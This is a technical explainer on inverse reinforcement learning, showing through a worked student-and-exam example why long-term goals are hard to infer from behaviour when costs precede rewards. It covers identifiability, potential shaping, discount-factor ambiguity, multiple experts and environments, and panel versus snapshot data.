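# Inferring long-term goals from behaviour when the costs come before the rewards

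## How rewards are inferred from actions, and what changes when costs come first

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a machine. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the agent takes, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. In IRL, an observer uses the behaviour, along with a description of the agent's surroundings and of how the agent chooses, to try to recover the reward function.

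Researchers were studying how to infer rewards from actions before the problem was called inverse reinforcement learning. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover the cost function it minimizes, and in the 1970s economists began to ask similar questions about people and firms. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch trace this history in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the question as a machine learning problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Two years later he and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

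A machine can learn to repeat a task by copying behaviour, without inferring the rewards behind it, but this works only until the surroundings change. A record of a commuter's turns is of little use once a road closes, whereas an observer who knows the commuter's destination can work out another route. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), prefer rewards for much this reason, since whoever has the reward function can compute a new course of action for a new environment. Leike, Krueger and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), add that people who understand a system's reward function know what the system is optimising for, which its behaviour alone may not reveal.

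IRL is hardest when an agent follows a costs-first plan, which is a long run of unpleasant steps taken to reach a distant goal, such as training for months before a race or saving for years to buy a house. Nearly all of what the observer records is then costs, and the payoff comes at or near the end, when the observer may no longer be watching.

### A student, three nights and an exam

Most work on IRL describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each moment the world is in some *state*, a description of everything that bears on what happens next. The agent picks an *action*. A *transition function* T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. The *reward function* R gives the number for that step, positive if the agent wants the step for its own sake and negative if it is a cost. (Ramachandran and Amir attach rewards to states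 alone, Cao and colleagues to a state and an action together; the difference matters little here.)

What the agent cares about is the *return*, the discounted sum of rewards along a course of action:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 one step ahead and 8.1 two steps ahead. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each state. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state.

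Suppose a student has an exam after three nights. Each night of study has a reward of −1. If she studies on all three nights, she sits the exam, which has a reward of 10. She can quit before any of the nights, which ends the episode with a reward of 0. Her discount factor is 0.9, and every transition is certain.

We find her best policy by working backwards from the exam, where she collects 10. Studying on the third night costs her 1 and brings her to a state worth 10 one step later, so its value is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. We then use that 8 as the future value for the second night, and so on back to the start.

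| State | Reward for studying tonight | Value of studying | Value of quitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before night 1 | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 4.58 | 0 |
| Before night 2 | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2 | 0 |
| Before night 3 | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 | 0 |
| At the exam | – | 10 | – |

The third and fourth columns show Q-values. Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Studying has a higher Q-value than quitting on all three nights, so the optimal student always studies.

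A student who looks only one step ahead sees −1 for studying and 0 for quitting, so she quits on the first night. She would quit even if she started just before the third night, because the exam would still be one step beyond her view. She has the same costs, surroundings and liking for a good result as the patient student, and differs only in how far ahead she looks. An observer who sees her quit and misjudges her horizon could easily conclude that she does not care about the exam.

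### From actions back to rewards

In Russell's original statement of the problem, as Ramachandran and Amir report it, an observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time and in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what the agent senses, and a model of the environment. The observer must find the reward function that the agent is optimising. Ng and Russell noted that there is usually no single answer, a problem they call degeneracy. Many different reward functions make the observed policy optimal, including, trivially, one that gives every action the same reward. They used a rule of thumb to choose the reward function that most sharply distinguishes the observed policy from other policies.

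Ramachandran and Amir preferred to keep all the candidates and give each a probability. They draw a small process of four states in which the agent's policy keeps bringing it back to one of them. A high reward in that state would explain the behaviour, but so would a high reward in either of two other states that it passes through on the way. To report one of these as the answer would be to claim more than the record supports. The observer instead starts from a prior, a probability for each reward function before seeing any behaviour, and updates it by Bayes' theorem:

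P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, R)

The posterior probability of a reward function is proportional to its prior probability times the product of the probabilities that an agent with those rewards would have taken each observed action. Multiplying these probabilities together assumes that the agent follows one fixed policy throughout. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume this, and also that the agent is trying to maximise its total reward and is not, say, experimenting to learn about its environment.

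The formula needs a behavioural model, an assumed link from the reward function to the policy. Perfect optimality makes a poor one, because a single slip would then have probability zero and would rule out the true reward function for good. The usual choice is softmax, also called Boltzmann rationality, under which the agent takes better actions more often but not always:

P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

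The sum runs over all the actions a′ available to the agent. The parameter β sets the amount of noise. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always taking the best action. Softmax can describe optimal behaviour as well as mistakes. Cao and colleagues derive the same form as the optimal policy of an agent that gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Their Q-values include future bonuses, so they differ slightly from those in the table.

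Suppose the observer knows the student's costs and discount factor, takes β to be 1, and initially thinks the exam is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2 to her. If it is worth 10, the probabilities that she studies on the three nights are 0.990, 0.998 and 0.9997, and their product is 0.988. If it is worth 2, the plan is not worth starting. The Q-values for studying are −1, −0.28 and 0.8, which give probabilities of 0.27, 0.43 and 0.69 and a product of 0.080. After watching her study on all three nights, the observer raises the probability that the exam is worth 10 from 50% to about 93%.

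The observer has inferred the payoff without seeing the exam. Every observed step carried a reward of −1, so the observer could learn about the payoff only through the behavioural model, which specifies how a distant reward of 10 should affect tonight's choice. A rough behavioural model may be enough when an agent's rewards arrive step by step, because the record shows what the agent likes, but when the costs come first, the inference depends almost entirely on the model.

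The prior can help with this inference. For planning problems, Ramachandran and Amir expect most states to have low or negative rewards and a few, the goals, to have high ones, so they suggest a prior with peaks at both ends of the range. The density they give covers only rewards from zero upwards, so an observer who wants to include costs has to extend it to negative values. Such a prior favours explanations in which the agent pursues a few goals over those in which it mildly likes everything along the way. This is reasonable if the observer already has reason to think that the agent is carrying out a plan, but otherwise it assumes much of what the observer set out to discover.

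### The argument of Steinhardt and Evans

Much of the interest in these questions comes from AI safety, where Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as a way for AI systems to learn human values. In a piece for the online magazine Edge, he imagined a household robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning and learns something about when coffee is desirable. The robot learns what its owner wants so that it can act on it, without coming to want coffee itself. Russell thought this would be hard because people are "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed", but he was encouraged by the vast amount of human behaviour that people have written down or filmed. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) write that specifying human preferences by hand may not be practical for a system that acts across many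 domains, and that IRL "may offer a viable approach".

In the 2017 essay *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans agreed that IRL was promising but worried that nobody observes a person's values directly. The algorithm adjusts its model of a person until the model predicts the person's actions, but a model can predict actions well and still be wrong about the values.

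They named three ways a wrong model of the agent can mislead the observer. First, the observer may be wrong about which actions are available. If the observer believes that an agent could have done something that was impossible for it, the observer may infer that the agent strongly prefers not to do it. Second, the observer may be wrong about what the agent knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes she knew it was closed will conclude that she wanted the walk. Third, the observer may be wrong about the agent's long-term plans. Their example is a person who studies every night to do well in a test.

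They gave two reasons why such plans make IRL harder. First, the observer probably lacks panel data, which follow the same individuals over time and would show a plan unfolding. Most records are short snapshots of many different people. Second, long plans make the inference sensitive to mis-specification. A model with the right goal but a slight error elsewhere can predict behaviour less accurately than a model with a badly wrong goal. This may happen when a person does 99 days of boring work for a payoff on day 100.

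Steinhardt and Evans gave these as two of a few reasons, and there are certainly more. The observer seldom knows how patient the agent is. People put off plans that matter to them, or drop them halfway, which an observer can mistake for indifference. The goal may not be a single payoff, and even a complete record of the agent's actions may fit several quite different goals.

### Mis-specification and identifiability

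Steinhardt and Evans say that last difficulty is related to the fragility that worried them, but "not the same thing". The two problems are easy to confuse because both can leave an observer with the wrong reward function.

*Identifiability* is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer. A student who never errs studies on all three nights whenever the discounted payoff, 0.729 times the value of the exam, exceeds the discounted cost of the nights, 2.71. She therefore studies for any exam worth more than about 3.72 to her. An observer with a perfectly correct model of her could watch a thousand such exams and still not know whether she values a pass at 4 or at 400. Noise in her choices makes it easier to infer the value. If she chooses by softmax with β = 1, she quits on the first night about 1% of the time when the exam is worth 10 and about 28% of the time when it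 is worth 5. With a long enough record, an observer can distinguish these two values, but only if the observer knows β, since doubling every reward and cost and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

*Mis-specification* occurs when the true process that produced the behaviour is not among the models the observer considers. Steinhardt's companion essay, *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, illustrates it with a straight line fitted to points on a curve. Even with plenty of points, the best line depends on which stretch of the curve they came from, and it is wrong on any other stretch. He adds a case closer to IRL, in which an analyst infers what drinks people like from what they buy. If people prefer cold drinks on warm days and the data do not include the temperature, the analyst's estimates of their tastes will be distorted, perhaps because the analyst attributes the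 effect of temperature to another variable that varies with the weather.

Suppose the student is patient, but the observer wrongly assumes she looks only one step ahead, again choosing by softmax with β = 1. On that assumption the exam cannot affect her choices, so three nights of study do not change the observer's beliefs about its value. If the observer is also unsure whether a night of study is worth −1 or +1 to her, the chance that she studies on any given night is 0.27 at −1 and 0.73 at +1. Three nights of study are therefore about 20 times as likely if she enjoys studying, and a second record like the first raises that ratio to about 400. Unlike the observer who could not tell 4 from 400 and stayed uncertain, this one becomes more confident in a false conclusion as the records accumulate.

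The two problems need different remedies. If the problem is identifiability, the observer needs another kind of evidence, and Steinhardt and Evans mention active learning, in which the observer has some influence over what to observe next. If the model is wrong, the observer has to widen the set of models until it includes one close to the truth. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a theoretical study of how far each problem extends under several common behavioural models, concludes that fully removing either one is unrealistic outside very narrow domains.

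Rohin Shah, who republished the Steinhardt and Evans essay in a 2018 series on value learning, pointed out that the worry about short-term data would disappear if the observer knew a person's entire policy, meaning what the person would do in every state. He is right about the data, but Cao and colleagues find that even the full policy and the correct behavioural model do not determine the rewards. They describe the basic difficulty as disentangling immediate rewards from future ones. For the student, that means working out how much of her motivation to study comes from the evening's work itself and how much from the exam.

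## What behaviour alone leaves undecided: a distant goal or an enjoyed task

The student who studies on all three nights may dislike studying but want the exam result, or she may like studying and have no interest in the exam. Suppose each night of study is worth +1 to her, and the exam and quitting are both worth 0. Studying is still her best choice every night. An observer who assumes that she always does what is best for her cannot tell her from a student for whom each night of study is worth -1 and reaching the exam is worth 10.

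Noisy choices distinguish these two students. With softmax choice and β = 1, the student who wants the exam studies more steadily as it approaches. The student who enjoys her evenings of study has fewer of them left to lose, so her Q-values for studying fall from 2.71 to 1.9 to 1, and her probability of studying falls from 0.94 to 0.87 to 0.73. But other ways of enjoying the work produce exactly the same choice probabilities as wanting the exam, and no record of choices, however long, can distinguish those from the exam-driven case.

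### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out how to construct such rewards by asking which changes to a reward function leave the best policy unchanged. The question matters to people who train artificial agents because they often add small rewards for progress and do not want the agent to pursue those and neglect the task.

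Their method, *potential shaping*, starts from a function Φ, called the potential, which gives each state any number at all and gives 0 to the end of the episode. For a step from state s to state s′, the new reward is

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential adds γΦ(s′) to the student's reward when she enters s′ and subtracts Φ(s′) when she leaves one step later. At her discount factor, the subtraction exactly cancels the addition.

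The proof takes a few lines. Suppose a course of action passes through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, where sₙ is the end of the episode. Shaping adds this to its return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

The intermediate terms cancel, leaving γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). Since Φ(sₙ) is 0, the new return is the old return minus Φ(s₀). (If the episode never ends, γⁿΦ(sₙ) tends to 0 as long as the potential is bounded and γ is below 1.) Φ(s₀) depends only on the starting state, so every course of action from that state loses the same amount and the best one stays best. The same is true of average returns when transitions are random.

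The Q-values become Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Softmax choice probabilities are also unchanged, because exp(β(Q − Φ)) equals exp(βQ) times exp(−βΦ), and the second factor appears in every term of the numerator and denominator, so it cancels.

In the student's case, the potential could be 0 before the first night, 3 before the second, 6.5 before the third, 10 at the exam and 0 at the end.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
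|---|---|---|
| Study on night 1 | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 1.7 |
| Study on night 2 | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 6.5 − 3 = 1.85 |
| Study on night 3 | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 6.5 = 1.5 |
| Sit the exam | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
| Quit before night 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Quit before night 2 | 0 | −3 |
| Quit before night 3 | 0 | −6.5 |

This student enjoys her evenings of study, is indifferent to the exam, and dislikes quitting more the further she has got. Her return from studying throughout is 1.7 + 0.9 × 1.85 + 0.81 × 1.5 = 4.58, the same as under the original rewards. Her return is also unchanged if she quits after one night (1.7 − 0.9 × 3 = −1) or after two (−1.9). The two sets of rewards give the same return for every course of action open to her but differ in which steps are pleasant.

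Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when one can be turned into the other by a combination of potential shaping, positive rescaling, and shifting reward among a step's possible outcomes without changing the step's average reward.

Under softmax-type choice in a single known environment, with γ and β known, the observer can determine the reward function up to potential shaping. Cao and colleagues prove that for each assignment of values to states, exactly one reward function fits the policy. Their counting argument is easy to check on the student example, which has seven rewards (studying or quitting on each of three nights, plus the exam). Her behaviour supplies only three probabilities, so four numbers stay free, one for the potential of each state before the end. *A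 Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the same result to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for models of forward-looking choice. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to more general state and action spaces, and adds that behaviour gives no information about the reward for steps that never occur.

If the agent never errs, even more reward functions fit. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the best policies, and potential shaping accounts for only some of them. For example, the student who gets +1 a night has the same best policy, although her reward function is outside the shaped family.

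### Trading patience for reward

The potential can be any function of the state, including the return the student can expect from that state if she acts as well as possible. That return is 4.58, 6.2 and 8 on the three nights and 10 at the exam. With this potential, the reward for studying on the first night is −1 + 0.9 × 6.2 − 4.58 = 0. The rewards for studying on the other two nights and for taking the exam are also 0. The reward for quitting is −4.58 on the first night, −6.2 on the second and −8 on the third.

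An agent with γ = 0 cares only about the present step. Given these rewards, she compares 0 for studying with −4.58 for quitting on the first night, and she studies. The patient student prefers studying by the same 4.58, so under softmax the two choose with identical probabilities every night, even though the patient student is working towards a distant goal and the other agent has no goal and just hates quitting. These rewards produce the same behaviour at any discount factor, because an agent who carries on receives only zeros and so has nothing to discount.

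An observer who assumes the agent is short-sighted will therefore find a reward function that fits. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods make this assumption tacitly. They show that if guided cost learning, an algorithm from 2016, allows rewards to vary over time, it fits the behaviour perfectly by returning the Q-value of each action minus the value of the state. For the student, these rewards are roughly 0 for studying and −4.58, −6.2 and −8 for quitting. The algorithm would have reproduced her behaviour without recovering the reward she gets from the exam.

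Intermediate guesses about patience have intermediate effects. Suppose the observer somehow knows that the exam is worth 10 and quitting is worth 0, and has enough data to know the student's choice probabilities exactly. With β = 1, the logarithm of the odds of studying is the margin by which she prefers it, so the observer can read off 4.58, 6.2 and 8. The reward for studying tonight is the margin minus γ times the value of the next state. The answer depends on the γ that the observer assumes:

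| Assumed discount factor | Reward for night 1 | Reward for night 2 | Reward for night 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.58 | 6.2 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1.48 | 2.2 | 3 |
| 0.9 (true) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1.62 | −1.8 | −2 |

All four rows fit the data perfectly. An observer who assumes the student is impatient concludes that she enjoys studying, while one who overestimates her patience concludes that she hates it.

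Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a general formula for the reward functions that are consistent with a perfectly optimal expert's behaviour. For any assumed discount factor between 0 and 1, the observer can choose any values for the states and any penalties for the actions the expert avoids, and obtain a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. A different assumption about the expert's patience can therefore be offset by a different reward function. When the costs of a plan come before its rewards, behaviour alone doesn't even show whether the reward for the work itself is positive or negative. Econometricians call this problem the non-identification of the discount factor.

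### What a second agent or a second environment adds

Suppose the student has a classmate with the same tastes but a discount factor of 0.5, and the observer knows both discount factors. On the third night, let d be the reward for studying minus the reward for quitting, and let X be the value of reaching the exam. The patient student's choices show a margin of 8, so d + 0.9X = 8. The classmate's show a margin of 4, so d + 0.5X = 4. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.4X = 4, so reaching the exam is worth 10 and d is −1.

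This works because the evening itself counts the same for both students, while the exam counts for more with the patient one. If neither cared about the exam, their difference in patience wouldn't matter on the third night. The shaped rewards fail here because potential shaping cancels out only when the student's discount factor matches the one in the shaping formula. Under the shaped rewards in the first table, the classmate would prefer studying on the first night by 3, whereas under the true rewards she prefers quitting by 0.5.

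Cao and colleagues prove the general result for agents with *entropy regularisation*, the bonus for varied choices that makes softmax behaviour optimal. If two such agents share a reward function and have known, distinct discount factors, or act in sufficiently different environments, the observer can recover the reward function up to a constant. The environment must be rich enough that the agents' actions have varied effects on what happens next. They tested this on a random problem with ten states and five actions, supplying the exact policies to rule out sampling error. With one policy, at γ = 0.95, fitting from six different starting points produced rewards that reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added the policy of an agent with γ = 0.25, the same procedure consistently recovered the true rewards, up to a constant and small numerical errors.

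The constant can change the sign of the reward for studying without changing the student's choices. If we add 2 to every evening of her life, including all the evenings after she quits or sits the exam, a night of study goes from −1 to +1 and a free evening from 0 to +2, but she chooses as before. Saying that she dislikes studying can therefore only mean that she would rather have the evening off.

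Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the requirement on the environment into a condition on the rank of a matrix, which an observer can check before collecting any data. They also found that if the state includes something that evolves on its own, such as the weather, the observer cannot fully recover the rewards, however many agents are observed. For example, a student who prefers sunny days cannot bring them about, so her preference never influences her choices. It would do so only if she gained some control over how much sunshine she gets, perhaps by moving abroad.

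In practice, the harder conditions to meet are that the two agents share their tastes and that the observer knows how patient each of them is. If the observer believes that the classmate's discount factor is 0.7, the subtraction gives 0.2X = 4. The exam now appears to be worth 20 and studying 10 worse than quitting. The observer can't detect the mistake from the third night, since these numbers fit both students' choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports the same problem in an experiment. In a toy domain with two experts, every pair of discount factors tested had a reward function that fitted, unique up to a constant, and about 40% of these reward functions generalised badly to new tasks. Adding experts helped, and in the full versions of the domains only the true discount factors fitted.

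The discount factors also need to be far apart. The value of the exam is the difference between the two margins divided by the difference between the two discount factors. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, an error of 0.1 in the difference between the margins shifts the calculated value by 0.25. With 0.9 and 0.89, the same error shifts it by 10, the exam's entire value. Cao and colleagues similarly note that their general result is stable only if the underlying system of equations is well conditioned.

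A second environment can replace the second student. Suppose the school cancels the exam after the second night and the student knows it. Her margin on the third night is then d, or −1, which together with the original margin of 8 again gives the exam a value of 10. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an observer who can set up any transitions on a given set of states needs only a small number of experiments, growing logarithmically, to learn as much about the rewards as theory allows. Real observers have less freedom. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes it as settled that two sufficiently different environments are enough, and addresses how to choose them from a fixed list when each demonstration is hard to obtain.

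Cao and colleagues let the reward depend on the state and the action, but Ng and colleagues let it depend on the next state too. Potential shaping in that second form preserves the best policy in every environment. If the exam is cancelled, a third night of study leads straight to the end, and its shaped reward becomes −1 + 0 − 6.5 = −7.5. Quitting is worth −6.5, so the student prefers it by 1, as she does under the original rewards. Cancelling the exam can thus distinguish a student who wants the result from one who likes studying as such, but not from one who likes studying because it brings the exam nearer. This hardly matters for predicting what she will do at the same discount factor, γ, since both reward functions lead to the same choices in every environment. A change in her patience does distinguish them, because γ is part of the shaping formula.

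### Assumptions used in place of more evidence

Often the observer has only one agent in one environment to learn from, and must use assumptions to supply the missing information. The lecture note divides these assumptions into restrictions on the form of the reward and normalisations that fix the potential.

A common restriction is that the reward depends only on the state. Tonight's reward is then the same whether the student studies or quits, so any preference between the two must come from what follows. Cao and colleagues show when this restriction is enough to recover the reward from one agent, up to a constant. If transitions are deterministic, the condition is that a chain of links connects all the states, where two states are linked if the agent can choose between them from some state. Because the student can quit on any night, the end of the episode is linked to every later night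 and to the exam. Only the first night is left out, and its reward cannot affect her choices because she collects it whatever she does.

The restriction gives −1.11 for each of the second and third evenings and 8.89 for the exam when applied to the student's choices. Each evening's cost now falls on the state that studying leads to, and is larger by a factor of 1/0.9 to make up for the delay. The costs still come before the reward. However, the method returns the same numbers for every student with these choice probabilities, including the one who enjoys studying and hates to quit. The observer finds a distant goal because the restriction rules out enjoyment of the work itself.

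Assuming that reward depends only on the state works for plans whose costs lie in the situations a person passes through, such as living in a cold flat to save money, but it accounts poorly for effort. If the student could walk or take the bus to the library and arrive at the same time either way, no state-only reward could explain why she always takes the bus. Cao and colleagues note that a state-only reward fitting a given policy may not exist. If an observer finds that none fits, they at least learn that the assumption is wrong.

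Another option is to prefer *sparse* rewards, in which most steps are worth zero. This does not fit a costs-first plan, even when the agent has a single goal, because the steps towards the goal have costs. The student's true reward function has four non-zero entries out of seven, for three nights and an exam. The version in which she has no goal and hates to quit has only three, so an observer who strictly prefers sparsity would choose it over the true one. Three is the minimum for these choice probabilities, but other reward functions also have three, including one in which the third night is worth zero and the exam is worth 8.89. If the observer allows only the exam to have a non-zero reward, the nights no longer have costs. Any positive value for the exam then explains why a student who never errs keeps studying, so the observer can't use her sacrifices to infer how much she wants the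 result.

Knowing the cost of the work narrows the possibilities, but does not show whether she is working towards the exam or dreading the shame of dropping out. An observer might learn this cost by asking her, or by watching her do similar work when nothing depends on it. Suppose the observer knows that each night has a cost of exactly 1. The potential must then grow by a factor of 1/0.9 at each step, which still leaves one number free. The exam may be worth 10 and quitting 0, or the exam may be worth 0 and quitting −7.29, −8.1 or −9, depending on the night.

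To settle that, the observer also has to know what quitting is worth to her. Setting this value to zero is a normalisation of the kind the lecture note describes, and it doesn't make predictions of her behaviour in the same surroundings less accurate. But it is a strong claim about her motives, because people who abandon long plans often lose fees, disappoint their families or feel that they have failed.

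An observer who doesn't know the cost can instead assume that it stays the same from night to night. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a related idea for rewards that vary over time, choosing explanations in which they change as few times as possible. Cao and colleagues prove that an unchanging reward can be recovered, up to a constant, from a single agent with a fixed deadline, if the environment is varied enough and the observer already knows the reward at the end. But in a costs-first plan, that final reward is usually what the observer wants to find.

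In the student's case, the observer can infer her patience, her costs and her goal by assuming that every night costs the same. If quitting is worth 0 and each night has the same unknown reward r, her three margins give three equations: r + γX = 8, r + 8γ = 6.2 and r + 6.2γ = 4.58. Their only solution is a discount factor γ = 0.9, a nightly reward r = −1 and an exam value X = 10. But this result is sensitive to small differences between nights. Suppose the second night is a little harder than the others and costs her 1.4. Her margins become 4.22, 5.8 and 8, and an observer who still assumes equal costs would infer a discount factor of about 0.72, an exam worth about 11, and a reward for studying of about +0.05, so the student would appear to enjoy the work.

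## Choosing which records of behaviour to use

The best record of a costs-first plan would follow one person from the first unpleasant step to the payoff and include what else she could have done at each point. Such records are rare because, although internet services routinely record their users, as Steinhardt and Evans note, hardly anyone tracks a single person for months, both online and offline. An observer is therefore more likely to have snapshots of different people at different times, which economists call *repeated cross-sections*, than panel data, which follow the same people over time.

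Some companies hold long records of individuals, but these tend to miss the rewards that come later. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, a student goes online most days to read course notes and Wikipedia for a class. The log contains her reading but is much less likely to show that she took the final exam, passed it or got an internship afterwards, although her emails may mention some of these. More months of the same log would add more studying and hardly any of its rewards. An observer would probably learn more by matching even a small part of the log to exam results.

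Films and books show the eventual reward more often, since a biography can cover a whole career. But they do not divide a life into states and actions, and films often jump forward in time, so the observer first has to work out what people did and in what situation. Authors also tend to write about plans that succeeded and to skip the dull middle, where most of the costs occur.

### What snapshots leave out

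Suppose everyone in one population studies on alternate days, half on odd days and half on even days. In a second population, half the people study every day and the other half never study. Records from a single day would show 50% studying in either population. Records of two consecutive days for each person would distinguish the populations, because everyone in the first studies exactly once, while people in the second study either twice or not at all.

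Two days of records are not always enough to tell populations apart. In a third population, everyone tosses a coin each day to decide whether to study. In a fourth, half the people study every other day, a quarter always study and a quarter never do.

| Population | Studying on any one day | Studying on both of two days | On exactly one | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alternates | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
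| Half always, half never | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Everyone tosses a coin | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Half alternate, a quarter always, a quarter never | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Telling the coin-tossers from the mixture takes a third day, because some coin-tossers study for two days and then rest, which nobody in the mixture does.

An observer who fits a single softmax agent to snapshots alone gets a probability of 0.5 in all four cases. This corresponds to a margin of 0 between studying and resting, so the observer concludes that people are indifferent between the two, although nobody in the second population is.

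When a plan's costs come before its rewards, the observer also has to allow for how far along each person is. Steinhardt and Evans note that people who act differently on the same day may have different plans or may be at different stages of the same plan. If 70% of students study on a given evening, perhaps every student wants to pass and 30% have already sat their exams, or perhaps 30% never cared. Election polls raise the same difficulty. When a candidate's support rises by 2 points after a speech, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her and 4% away. Demographic data help because the observer can look for shifts within each group, but Steinhardt and Evans are unsure whether such data help enough.

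Rohin Shah has remarked that knowing a person's entire policy would remove the worry about data. This suggests a partial solution, because the observer need not see the states in order. One evening from each stage of the plan would work as well as an unbroken run, provided the evenings come from the same student or from similar students. In a uniform population, snapshots could therefore be enough if they include the time left until each person's exam.

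Two practical problems remain despite this remark, besides the ambiguity of rewards that persists even when the policy is known. First, people never reach some of the states in which the observer wants to see how they act. For example, a student who always quits on the first night never shows what she would do on the third. Second, when people differ, their pooled choices are not the policy of any one of them.

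### How a mixed population can seem to have a goal

Pooling records can even lead us to infer a goal that nobody has. Suppose that, in the earlier example of the three nights before the exam, no student cares about the exam or thinks beyond the current night. Half of them enjoy studying and study with probability 0.95 each night they are still in the course. The other half mildly dislike it and study with probability 0.4. Students who quit the course do not return.

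| | Night 1 | Night 2 | Night 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share studying, among those still in the course | 67.5% | 78.7% | 86.7% |

The share rises because students who dislike studying tend to drop out first, while each student's own probability of studying stays the same. But an observer who treats these percentages as one typical student's policy will think she studies more and more steadily as the exam approaches, as a student who wants the result would.

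The observer can then calculate rewards from the percentages, assuming γ = 0.9 and β = 1 and setting the value of quitting to 0. The log odds of 0.73, 1.31 and 1.88 give rewards of about −0.45 for the first night and −0.38 for the second. If the reward for the third night is also about −0.4, the reward for the exam is about 2.5. The observer would therefore infer that people accept negative rewards early for a larger reward later, although no one in this population has such a plan.

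An observer who can choose should prefer records of the same people attempting several plans, because a second course would reveal the mistake. If the students were all alike, 67.5% of those who finished the first course would study on the first night of the second. In the mixed population, 91% of the finishers study that night, because 93% of them are people who enjoy studying. Following each student through the three nights of a single course would not help. A student's record ends when she quits, so the records would show only the night on which each student quit, and the observer can already work out how many quit each night from the snapshots.

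### How many observations per person

Economists study this problem with *dynamic discrete choice models*, which have the same parts as the student example, usually with softmax choice. *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models* (Aguirregabiria, Gu and Luo, 2018) distinguishes true dynamics from spurious dynamics. In true dynamics, a person's past choices affect her current ones. Spurious dynamics, like the rising percentages above, come from lasting differences between people that the observer cannot see.

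One way to separate the two is to compare sequences of choices in which the lasting differences cancel. Suppose students can now take a night off and come back. One student studies with probability 0.5 after a night off and 0.8 after a night of study. For a less keen student, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.5. For both students, a night of study multiplies the odds of studying the next night by four.

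After a night off, the first student has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 of resting and then studying on the next two nights, and a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05 of studying, resting and studying. The second student's probabilities are 0.08 and 0.02. If yesterday's choice had no effect, the two sequences would be equally common. The first is four times as likely as the second for both students, so the observer can measure the effect of yesterday's choice without knowing how keen each student is or how many keen students there are. The comparison requires records of four consecutive nights, including the starting night.

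This example assumes the student doesn't look ahead. People who do look ahead differ in how they value the future as well as in how much they like studying. Aguirregabiria and colleagues prove that the same approach still works if only the most recent choice matters. The value of the future then depends on what the student does tonight, not on what she did last night, so it acts as one more lasting difference between people and cancels with the others. If it also matters how long she has kept going, the value of the future changes from night to night, and the approach can no longer measure some of the effects. This is true of costs-first plans, since each completed step brings the payoff closer.

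Shin (2026), in *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Process and Unobserved Heterogeneity*, considers a variable that responds to a person's earlier choices and influences later ones, such as a student's marks in practice tests. Study may affect each person's marks differently, in ways the observer does not know. Three observations after the starting one are enough to measure the effect of yesterday's choice, but comparing sequences never gives the effect of the marks, however many nights the record covers. To cancel the differences between people, the observer can compare only sequences that contain each combination of mark, choice and next mark the same number of times. Good marks and study then coincide equally often in all these sequences, so comparing them cannot reveal the effect of the marks. Shin also shows that the failure is not limited to this method, and proposes extra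 restrictions under which the effect can be found.

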